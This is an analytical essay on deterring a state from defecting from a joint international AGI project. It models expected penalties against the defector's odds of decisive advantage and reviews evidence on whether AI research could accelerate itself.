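# Punishing a defector from a joint AGI project when its bid for decisive advantage may fail

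## What a joint AGI project is and why punishing a defector is hard

A joint AGI project is a frontier AI programme that several states run together while agreeing not to pursue one separately. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most or all cognitive work as well as people can. Frontier systems are the most capable of their day, and only a few organisations have the money and chips to train them. Supporters see a joint project mainly as a way out of a race. A state that expects a rival to build AGI first has a reason to hurry and cut corners on safety, and a shared programme would remove that reason for as long as everyone stayed in it.

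Keeping members in a joint AGI project is difficult because one could leave, build advanced AI alone, and get so far ahead that its former partners could no longer punish it. States often hold agreements together by threatening whoever breaks them, but threats of later punishment do little to deter a country that expects to be out of reach by then.

### What members would pool and give up

The most concrete proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought, a research organisation, borrows the design from Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose firms matter to the supply of advanced chips. They would invest money in return for equity, and votes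 would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% together. Another 10% would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be for sale.

Members would also pool things that are harder to take back than money. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. Anyone with enough chips and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can run the model without its makers. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, giving each founder a part, and allowing decryption only if two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agree.

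In return, members would give up frontier training outside the project. This is a bigger sacrifice for the leader, which gives up its lead, than for states that were already behind. Forethought's kill switches and split weights reflect this. They are meant to guard against defection by the United States in particular, which would have the most votes and the most hardware on its own soil. Forethought calls the note a work in progress and its specifics "almost certainly off-base", so the numbers are best read as one worked-out possibility.

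### Neighbouring proposals

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen and five co-authors published in July 2026, is better known, but it is not quite a joint project. It is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people at nearly all cognitive tasks, from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still train their own models, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time.

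Under Plan A, the parties keep their programmes separate but share oversight, and each side could wreck the other's newer computers. It could do this either through kill switches or by attacking data centres placed in third countries (American ones in Mongolia, Chinese ones in Canada), where an attack would be less likely to start a war.

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country training in secret on the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. In one branch of the scenario, the covert programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents (a unit based on one Nvidia chip), compared with some 200 million in existence at the start of 2029. The estimate of more than a decade matters a lot, but it comes from the plan's own designers and assumes that progress depends more on computing power than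 on clever ideas.

A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the scenario gives its parties no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying each other's computers. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness plus mutual vulnerability would still be better than the status quo. Whoever is right about Plan A, a joint project would need such a procedure, because its members would be steering a single programme and a member that kept losing arguments about it would have a continuing reason to leave.

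Other proposals involve no joint development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a treaty under which states would not develop superintelligence until they could do so safely. Its drafters acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI and that verification might leak sensitive information.

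### Where things stand in December 2026

No joint AGI project exists. The closest thing to one is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory with more than €1 billion in announced resources. France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched it on 2 December, as Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reported. The states are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. If each processor matched an H100, that would be roughly a fortieth of the covert programme in the Plan A branch. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives its purpose as reducing reliance on American and Chinese providers. The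 reported terms include no promise to stop separate work, so a member could train any model at home without defecting.

A joint project without both Washington and Beijing would leave out one of the main racers, and so far the two governments have only reached the stage of talks. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected it to cover methods for testing models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said that the two countries would go on competing. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while President Xi asked for coordination on safety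 (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

In a wider initiative, 22 leaders asked UN member states in September to explore an institution that could set standards for frontier AI and enable verification. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the statement, which is not binding.

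### What defection would look like

Defection means leaving the project, openly or in secret, to develop advanced AI alone. In an open defection, a government announces that it is leaving, or just stops complying, and calls its researchers home. Alexander mentions two of the many precedents in arms control: New START, the nuclear treaty that was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. Because the partners know about an open defection, their response window, the time they have to act before the defection becomes irreversible, opens on the day of the announcement.

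A member can secretly train its own model on hidden chips while it stays in the project, votes, and collects its share of the benefits. Its partners may not find out until most of their time to respond has passed. The secret training is slower, though, because hidden chips are few.

A member could also seize what the partners built together. Forethought's example is the United States taking full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI. The slow work of training would already be done, and all the partners would have paid for it. Split encryption guards against theft of the weights, but it doesn't stop researchers from using what they know. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked how the deal would stay stable if the United States and China, while monitoring each other's laboratories, both learned of an extremely efficient recipe for superintelligence.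 Each could then run it in secret.

Defection is a harder problem for a joint project than for a joint halt. A state that leaves a halt resumes from roughly where it stopped, but a state that leaves a successful project takes knowledge, and perhaps weights, that it might never have produced alone. A more successful project therefore leaves its defectors better equipped.

### Decisive advantage, sanctions and credible threats

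A decisive advantage is a lead so large that the other states together can no longer coerce or punish its holder. Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", from *Superintelligence* (2014), is a larger lead, sufficient for complete domination of the world. A defector needs only to be safe from its former partners, and it might be safe without being able to rule them. Whether AI could give any state even the smaller lead is disputed.

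A sanction is a loss that the partners impose on a defector because it defected. Forethought lists a number of threats that other countries might use to bring the United States into a project, and most would serve equally well as sanctions on a member that left:

- refusing to supply chips or the machines that make them
- closing markets to its AI products
- forbidding citizens to work on its AI projects
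- cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres

A threat is credible if those who made it would still want to carry it out when the time came, which is a stricter test than being able to. The Netherlands could do real harm by withholding the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. But this would cost ASML sales and anger a powerful country, and the Netherlands would gain little if the defection could no longer be undone. A government considering defection may foresee this and doubt the threat from the start.

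Forethought suggests that threats to bring the United States in "might not even need to be particularly credible", since the project would require so little of it. That reasoning does not apply to defection. A defector could gain freedom from all later punishment, so a half-believed threat would do little to deter it.

### Internal stability, and why a climate club has it easier

Coalition theory has a name for what a joint project would need. A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving while the others stayed. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues set out the condition in 1983 for price cartels, and economists later applied it to environmental treaties. In symbols, for every member i of a coalition M,

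π_i(M) ≥ π_i(M without i),

where π_i stands for what member i gets. The definition is silent on why leaving fails to pay. Membership may simply be attractive, or life outside may be unpleasant because the members make it so.

Climate treaties tend to give their members a reason to quit. A country that leaves saves the cost of cutting its emissions and still gets most of the benefit of the others' cuts. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a remedy he called a climate club, whose members adopt a common target for the price of carbon and charge a uniform tariff on imports from all nonmembers. In his model, modest tariffs were enough to hold a large coalition together.

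The tariff works because free-riders are certain to face it. A country outside the club pays it every year on everything it sells to members, and nothing it gains by skipping carbon cuts exempts it. Members also have little reason to waive the tariff because they collect the revenue, so the threat is credible without much effort.

Forethought's scheme includes part of this, because it would cut off AI-related trade with countries that keep training frontier models. That would hurt a country that needs the project's AI or its chips. A defector that has gained a decisive advantage by leaving may need neither, and could perhaps force the trade open again.

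### Iklé's question

Arms controllers faced an earlier form of this problem. Around 1960, much of the debate over nuclear agreements was about detection, such as how many inspectors and seismic stations were needed. In *After Detection – What?* (1961), Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that detection alone does not deter a would-be violator. The violator must also expect to lose more from the injured parties' reaction than it would gain from the violation.

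German rearmament between the wars is a clear case. In March 1935 Hitler publicly announced conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade, so nobody had to detect the violation. Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35% the size of Britain's.

Tracing 98.5% of the world's chips helps detect a violation, but it leaves open Iklé's question of what to do after detection. In 1935 the victims of the violation had the power to react but lacked the will. In a joint AGI project, the violation itself might remove the partners' power to react, however willing they were.

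If a member were certain that leaving would give it a decisive advantage, no later penalty could deter it, however severe, because the other members could never impose one. Only a measure that took effect before the advantage was complete, or that could reach the defector despite that advantage, would affect its decision.

A government that defects from a joint AGI project is unlikely to be certain of success, since nobody has built AGI yet. Let p be the defector's own estimate of the probability that defecting gives it a decisive advantage. With probability 1 − p, defection ends in the failure branch, where the defector has no decisive lead and its partners still control their markets, their chip factories and perhaps the switches on its data centres. The partners can impose the penalty, S, only in this branch, so a member deciding whether to defect faces an expected penalty of (1 − p) ×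 S. If S were 40 units, for illustration, a member that gives itself a 25% chance of success should expect a loss of 30, and one that is 90% sure should expect a loss of 4. For given stakes, leaving is worthwhile despite the threat when p is above a certain value, called the break-even odds.

Because p is the defector's own estimate, a threat that deters a cautious government can fail to deter an overconfident one with the same chips and the same real chance of success.

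## When a penalty that falls only on failure is enough

A government that is thinking of leaving a joint AGI project has two payoffs to compare. Staying gives it C. Leaving gives it V if it reaches a decisive advantage and F − S if it doesn't, which is whatever a failed breakaway is worth, less the penalty. If it succeeds with probability p, leaving pays on average

pV + (1 − p)(F − S),

and the government has no reason to leave while this is no more than C. The number p covers everything that might let a defector escape, including partners who notice too late to act, a danger that Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models for secret advances during a pause. For now, assume that the government cares only about averages and neither fears nor enjoys risk.

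To find how large the penalty must be, separate S from the rest. Staying is at least as good as leaving when

(1 − p)S ≥ pV + (1 − p)F − C.

The right-hand side is the temptation, meaning the average gain from leaving if nobody punished it. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the smallest penalty that deters:

S = [pV + (1 − p)F − C] / (1 − p).

One can also fix the penalty and ask whom it deters. Setting the payoff from leaving equal to C and collecting the terms in p gives p(V − F + S) = C − F + S, so the break-even odds are

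p* = (C − F + S) / (V − F + S).

A member stays in the project while p, the probability that its bid would succeed, is below a threshold p*. This threshold is what a defector loses by failing instead of staying, divided by the gap between its best and worst outcomes.

This is the internal stability condition with a gamble in place of the outside payoff, and it also assumes that the other members stay. A member that expects a partner to defect soon will put a lower value on C, so the same penalty will be less likely to deter it.

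The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (the average of how much he values each outcome, weighted by probability) exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources elsewhere. In Becker's formula, the offender keeps the proceeds whether or not he is convicted, and is punished only if he is. A defector that fails, however, loses the prize as well as being punished, and one that succeeds cannot be punished. Stealing more does not make a burglar harder to arrest, but the better a defector's AI programme does, the less anyone can do about it.

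### The baseline example

Suppose, for illustration, that V = 100, C = 60 and F = 50. A failed defector is 10 units worse off than a loyal member before anyone punishes it, because it has given up its share of the project and spent resources on a race it lost.

Suppose the government thinks its bid has an even chance of success. Without a penalty, leaving yields 75 on average, 15 more than staying. The partners can punish it only if the bid fails, which happens half the time, so they need a penalty of 30 to offset the gain of 15.

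| Chance of success, p | Average payoff from leaving, with no penalty | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 65 | about 7 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 85 | about 83 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 350 |

At p = 0.2 the partners need no penalty, because the risk of ending up with 50 instead of 60 is enough to deter defection. At p = 0.9 they need a penalty seven times as large as everything a failed defector has.

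The temptation grows slowly down the table, from 0 to 35. The penalty grows much faster, for a reason that is easier to see after rearranging the formula:

S = (V − C) × p/(1 − p) − (C − F).

Here V − C is what the defector gains by succeeding, C − F is what it loses by failing even without a penalty, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, which are 1 when p = 0.5 and 9 when p = 0.9. With the illustrative numbers, S = 40 × p/(1 − p) − 10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the defector's chance of suffering the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the penalty has to offset a more likely gain while being imposed less often. Together, these two changes multiply the odds by nine.

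This makes misjudging a confident defector much more serious than misjudging a doubtful one. If the partners think p is 0.30 when it is 0.35, their threat falls about 4 units short. If they think p is 0.90 when it is 0.95, they need a penalty of 750 and their threat falls 400 short.

The example also assumes that failing is worse than staying, but it might not be, because a defector keeps what it learned from the project. If F were 65, the penalty needed would be 40 × p/(1 − p) + 5, so the partners would have to threaten even a member that was certain to fail. This is closer to the climate case, where a member gains by leaving unless it is punished.

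### Rebels and failed attempts

Rebels face a similar gamble, because a new regime does not punish the people who put it in power. The economist Gordon Tullock analysed their choice. In the terms of Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, a person who joins a revolt may collect a private reward if it wins and suffer a private penalty if it fails, so the reward counts in proportion to the chance of victory and the penalty in proportion to the chance of defeat. Call the reward R, the penalty P and the chance of victory L. Leaving out the risk of injury and any pleasure in taking part, joining pays when LR > (1 − L)P, or

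L/(1 − L) > P/R.

Here too, the penalty needed to deter people from joining a revolt depends on its odds of success. If the revolt has a one in five chance of succeeding, a penalty worth a quarter of the reward is enough. If it has a four in five chance, the penalty has to be four times the reward.

Tullock sees revolution as a paradox because the public benefits of a better government hardly affect a person's decision to join. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* explains that one person's participation barely changes the chance that the revolution succeeds, so it barely changes the benefits that person can expect. A state leaving a joint AGI project is different because its own decision raises its chance of decisive advantage from roughly zero to p. The whole prize therefore counts in its decision, and it should be harder to deter than one more rebel.

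Leaders of revolts are a closer match. *Rational Choice Round Robin and Rebellion*, which draws on Tullock's work, points out that the leader bears the brunt of the punishment if a rebellion fails, so everyone would rather follow than lead. The first member to leave a project would likewise face all its former partners, while the next would face fewer. If the first departure halved the penalty that the rest could impose on a second defector, from 50 to 25, the second defector's break-even odds would fall from 0.6 to about 0.47. A penalty large enough to deter the first departure could therefore be too small to deter others once one member had left.

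Criminal lawyers have debated a related question, whether it makes sense to punish failed attempts. According to *Punishing Attempts*, sceptics argue that people who attempt a crime expect to succeed, so a penalty for failure adds nothing to the deterrent. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected this argument because someone may believe he will go unpunished if he succeeds and still fear what will happen if he fails. A defector seeking a decisive advantage is in the same position, so a penalty for failure adds to the deterrent unless the defector is sure of success.

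Shavell argued in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (1990) that punishing attempts makes sanctions more likely, at less expense than prosecuting more of the people who cause harm. This is most useful when the authorities cannot make the sanction itself any larger. The fine needed to deter someone may exceed everything he owns, as Shavell explained in an earlier article, *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1985). Suppose that a crime succeeds half the time, that the police catch half of those who try it, and that the fine is already at its limit. An offender then has a one-in-four chance of paying the fine if courts punish only successful crimes, and a one-in-two chance if they punish failures too.

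A defector from a joint AGI project faces penalties only if it fails, apart from any losses that might reach it even after it wins, whereas penalties for failing at an ordinary crime add to the penalties for succeeding.

Shavell also addresses how severe the penalty should be. If a court knows all about an attempt, it can work out the harm that might have resulted and set the sanction as high as the one for causing that harm. If it knows less, it should try to learn how likely the attempt was to succeed. In his 1985 article, Shavell finds nothing in deterrence theory to support the criminal law's habit of punishing attempts more lightly. The partners of a failed defector might do the same, since a failed bid may have done little visible damage, but the penalty won't deter members who expect such leniency.

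Shavell allows for lighter sanctions where the attempt was less dangerous than the completed act. This is consistent with the illustrative numbers, in which the partners need no penalty at p = 0.2. But a court could judge only how dangerous an attempt really was, whereas deterrence depends on how likely the defector thought it was to succeed. A reckless government may have needed a heavy threat to keep it in the project even if its plan was hopeless.

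### Capped and unreliable penalties

If zero on the illustrative scale represents a state that has lost everything its former partners can take, the largest penalty they can impose on a failed defector is 50. The break-even probability of success is then (60 − 50 + 50)/(100 − 50 + 50) = 0.6, and no threat the partners can make will deter a member that thinks its chances are higher.

Raising the cap would help less and less. The first 50 units of penalty raise the break-even odds from 0.2 to 0.6, the next 50 raise them to 0.73, and another 50 only to 0.80. The break-even odds never reach 1, however large the penalty. In practice the cap may be well below a state's total wealth. Partners would hesitate to ruin a state with nuclear weapons, for instance, and if they were willing to take only 20 units, the break-even odds would be about 0.43.

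The partners may also fail to impose the penalty at all. If a failed defector expects them to act only with probability q, it faces an average penalty of qS, and qS takes the place of S in the formula for p*. A penalty of 50 that arrives half the time works like a certain 25, which brings p* down from 0.6 to 35/75, or about 0.47. The partners could make up for the doubt by threatening 100 instead, but not if 50 is all they can take. (Whether they would really go through with it is a separate problem, because q depends on what punishment would cost them when the time came.)

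Jeremy Bentham held that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". Becker showed that this is correct when the authorities can choose the punishment but cannot affect its probability. When they can choose both, the best policy is to raise both for a more damaging offence. Partners who cannot influence a defector's odds of success can choose only the punishment, so they can follow Bentham's advice until the penalty reaches its cap.

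Partners who can make a bid more likely to fail might be tempted to rely on a harsher penalty instead. Becker noted that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a state can cut the chance of conviction almost to zero, raise the punishment to compensate, and save most of the cost of policing. In a joint project, that would mean few inspectors and a very severe penalty. Becker thought these savings helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but caught few offenders.

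He also noted a weakness in the policy, which he credited Evsey Domar with pointing out. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. English law at that time prescribed death for some lesser offences, but the authorities seldom carried it out. A harsher penalty can therefore deter less. If the partners could impose a penalty of 100 but would do so only one time in three, the break-even odds would be 0.52, which is worse than the 0.6 they would get from a reliable penalty of 50.

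Partners can also punish the wrong member. In a later lecture Becker observed that a state choosing between severity and certainty should consider how likely it is to punish innocent people. The formula is easy to extend. Suppose a loyal member runs a risk e that its partners mistake it for a secret defector and impose S anyway. Staying is now worth C − eS, and the penalty needed becomes

S = [pV + (1 − p)F − C] / (1 − p − e).

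With a 5% risk of false accusation (e = 0.05), the penalty needed at p = 0.7 rises from 83 to 100. At p = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the divisor is zero, and the threat does not deter because a loyal member is as likely to be punished as a defector. If e were any higher, a loyal member would be more likely to be punished than a defector, so the threat would give members a reason to leave.

### Making it better to stay

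An extra unit of C lowers the penalty needed by 1/(1 − p) units, because a member gets C for certain if it cooperates but suffers S only if it defects and fails. A unit of C therefore deters as much as two units of S when p = 0.5 and ten when p = 0.9. Similarly, in Becker's account of crime, a rise in the income people can earn legally reduces the number of offences.

Suppose the partners improve the terms of membership so that C rises from 60 to 70. The penalty needed drops from 30 to 10 at p = 0.5, from 83 to 50 at p = 0.7, and from 350 to 250 at p = 0.9. If the partners can still take no more than 50 from a failed defector, the break-even probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7. With C left at 60, raising it to 0.7 would require a penalty of 83, which is more than they can take.

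Providing 10 more units of benefit may burden the partners more than threatening 33 more units of penalty, as long as the member believes the threat. They have to provide the benefit for as long as the member stays, whereas a threat that works takes little from them because nobody has to carry it out. In Becker's accounting, too, society bears the burden of punishment only when someone commits an offence and is convicted. With a serious contender, though, the extra benefit is probably the better option, since the partners have likely already threatened all they can.

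It also matters where the extra benefit comes from. Letting a member use the project's models more may take very little from the others, but giving one member more equity or votes leaves another with a smaller share. Suppose two members both start at C = 60 and the partners move 10 units from one to the other. With a penalty of 50, the break-even chance of success becomes 0.7 for the member who gains and 0.5 for the member who loses, so the transfer makes the first less inclined to defect and the second more inclined.

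A smaller prize lowers the penalty needed, much as better terms do. If V were 80 instead of 100, perhaps because the partners would stay strong enough to limit what a winner could do, the penalty needed at p = 0.7 would be about 37. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find something similar in their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models a game where two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less bad a catastrophe has to be for pausing to be rational. The states in this game are held back by the risk of losing control of the AI, rather than by punishment. Losing control would harm both sides, and the risk is set at 15% for a state that races.

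### Cautious governments and gamblers

The analysis so far assumes that the government cares only about its average payoff. A cautious government would value each extra unit less than the one before, and a gambler would value it more. To see how much this matters, suppose the cautious government values x units at √x, so that 100 units are twice as good as 25, and the gambler values x units at x², so that 100 units are four times as good as 50. These functions, like the payoffs, are invented. The table gives the break-even odds for each type of government under four penalties.

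| Government | No penalty | 25 for certain | 50, half the time | 50 for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Indifferent to risk | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gambler | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Under the full penalty of 50, the cautious government values success at 10, staying at about 7.75 and punished failure at 0, so it needs a 77% chance of success before it will leave. The gambler values the same outcomes at 10,000, 3,600 and 0, so it will leave if that chance is above 36%. At an even chance, it would leave even if failure meant losing everything.

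A taste for long shots makes a government harder to deter, but the effect is smaller when its bid is unlikely to succeed. If the chance of success, p, is 0.2, a penalty of about 5 deters such a government, while a risk-neutral one needs no penalty. At p = 0.3, the penalty must be about 21 for the first and 7 for the second. For middling values of p, a government that likes long shots is impossible to deter, even though threats can still deter a risk-neutral one.

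The two middle columns have the same average penalty, but how well each deters a government depends on its attitude to risk. Becker showed more generally that raising the severity of punishment deters cautious people more than raising its probability by the same percentage, while the opposite holds for people who like risk. Partners can deter a cautious member with a severe penalty that they might not carry out, but a milder penalty that is sure to follow would work better against a member that likes risk.

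It is hard to say which type a real government would be. Becker cited estimates from American states, covering seven felonies, in which crime usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the length of the sentence. He took this as a sign that offenders like risk. Fluet and Mungan describe another explanation, proposed by Mungan and Klick in 2014. An offender who is caught may also have to give up what he gained, so a higher chance of capture raises both his expected punishment and the chance that he loses his gains. He will then respond more to probability even if he has no taste for risk.

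That explanation fits a defector well, since one that fails misses the prize and also suffers the penalty. Suppose a government is indifferent to risk and faces a 40% chance of failure and a penalty of 25 units. Raising the penalty by a tenth, to 27.5, lowers its average payoff from leaving by 1 unit. Raising its chance of failure by a tenth, to 44%, lowers that payoff by 3. To the extent that partners can affect the odds, they do more by raising the chance of failure than by raising the penalty in the same proportion.

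## How uncertain returns to AI capability set the odds of success

A defector gains a decisive advantage only if five steps succeed. After leaving, it must keep enough chips, researchers and model weights to carry on. Its AI systems must speed up AI research, and the speed-up must give it a long lead over its former partners. That lead must protect it even from countries with nuclear weapons. The defector must also stay in control of the system it builds. Its chance of success, p, is the product of the chances of these five steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded.

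Because p is the product of five chances, it can be much lower than any one of them. A government that is 90% sure of every step has p = 0.59, so in the illustrative example a penalty of 50, which puts the break-even odds at 0.6, would just keep it in the project. With chances of 0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, which are also invented, p is only 0.10. Slightly more optimism about every step can raise p a lot. Adding 0.1 to each of those five numbers more than doubles p, to 0.22, and leaving is then the better choice unless the partners threaten a penalty.

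Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes this kind of estimate for a different question, whether the threat of attacks on data centres will slow American AI by six months or more. It assigns 70%, 60% and 60% to three premises and multiplies them to get about 25%, treating them as largely independent. A defector's five steps are not independent, because more chips help with several of them, and a very fast acceleration makes a long lead more likely but control harder. Some routes also skip a step, since a member that seized a finished AGI would have less research left to do.

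### Chips, researchers and weights

A government that leaves with a copy of the weights still needs chips to run the model and improve it. Delaney suggests that China might fail to compete with the United States even with the same models, because it has fewer chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs in 2024 and the other 90% for experiments. A defector that takes the weights doesn't have to repeat the final run, but it needs chips for experiments before it can build a better model.

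A defector that cannot buy more chips also falls behind over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a defector that kept all its chips but got no new ones would have 30% of its starting share of world capacity after one year and 9% after two. Extra researchers, human or artificial, might make up for some of the missing chips, but when Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing, their results were inconclusive.

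Weights are easier to take than chips. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) mention a five-level security scale whose top level can stop a state's highest-priority operation. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three. Weak security would help a member steal the project's weights, and would later help its former partners steal the improved version. The side with more chips would gain more from stolen weights.

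### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Many people who expect AI to give a decisive advantage think it will come from a feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable and more capable systems help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up even if the number of researchers, the stock of chips and other outside inputs stay the same. A defector under sanctions would be in a similar position, because it could not count on getting more inputs from abroad.

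Diminishing returns work against the loop, because good ideas get harder to find. To compare the two forces, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point of AI capability
- the number of points of capability gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by one unit on a logarithmic scale, which means multiplying it by about 2.7

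Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. If the product is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, growth slows unless outside inputs keep rising.

Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. Capability, measured on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of efficiency. Each additional index point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

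Recent experience suggests less than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with Claude. That is 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their speedup. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, surveyed technical workers and found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% a point.

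The 15% threshold is uncertain and depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold for all the steps of building a model. If research effort still tripled each year, tenfold progress would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. Research effort has probably grown faster than that lately, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. At 1.5-fold the threshold would be about 42%. A secret programme on a few hidden chips might be nearer to the small-scale figure, so the loop could take off for a large project and fail for a small defector.

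That could happen if new algorithms pay off only in very large training runs, because better algorithms would then eventually stop helping a programme with a fixed number of chips. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same data could also mean researchers found algorithms suited to huge runs because they expected to have more chips every year. A defector that was short of chips would look for different ones.

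By the laboratories' own figures, AI is doing more of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better choices in AI research than people did 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models in-house had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

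Much of this evidence measures how much the laboratories use AI rather than how much faster they make discoveries, and all of it comes from companies that sell the models. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without finding eight times as many improvements. Every measure is still trending upward, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per index point to keep rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is a loose first draft and that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

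An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose training has two stages, each using half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that stage's computing by 90% would make the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient, and even eliminating the stage would only double efficiency. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. A defector that mistook the early gains for a lasting acceleration would overestimate its chances.

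The defector and its partners could not tell from the speed of AI progress whether that progress had become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to AI research. The number is above 1 when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. In this model, it can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1. In August 2025, before most of the laboratories' figures appeared, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that the effective computing behind AI would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the superforecasters, people with a strong record of predictions, said 8%.

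### From a faster programme to a lead that protects

Even if AI research does accelerate, the defector gains a lead only if its partners' research accelerates less. Partners that keep the project running start with the same algorithms and perhaps the same weights, so the same feedback loop can speed up their research. To pull ahead, the defector needs more chips, a willingness to skip precautions, or partners who take months to agree on a response.

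Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people overestimate the chance of a decisive advantage even for a country that gets to AGI first. They think dominance might require a large gap in capability rather than reaching a certain level first, so that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Several things keep gaps small. Pushing the frontier forward costs more than catching up, partly because a follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model. The follower can also steal the leader's weights. A frightened rival might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, and even a brief disruption could shorten the lead.

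They admit that none of this is conclusive. AI may help the leader improve its security, and a rapid run of algorithmic improvements could open a gap before anyone copies them. Delaney agrees that the gap matters rather than any threshold, so a one-week lead would not give the United States supremacy over China. He adds that a small lead could widen quickly once one side had automated its research, since it could use its AI to interfere with the other side's.

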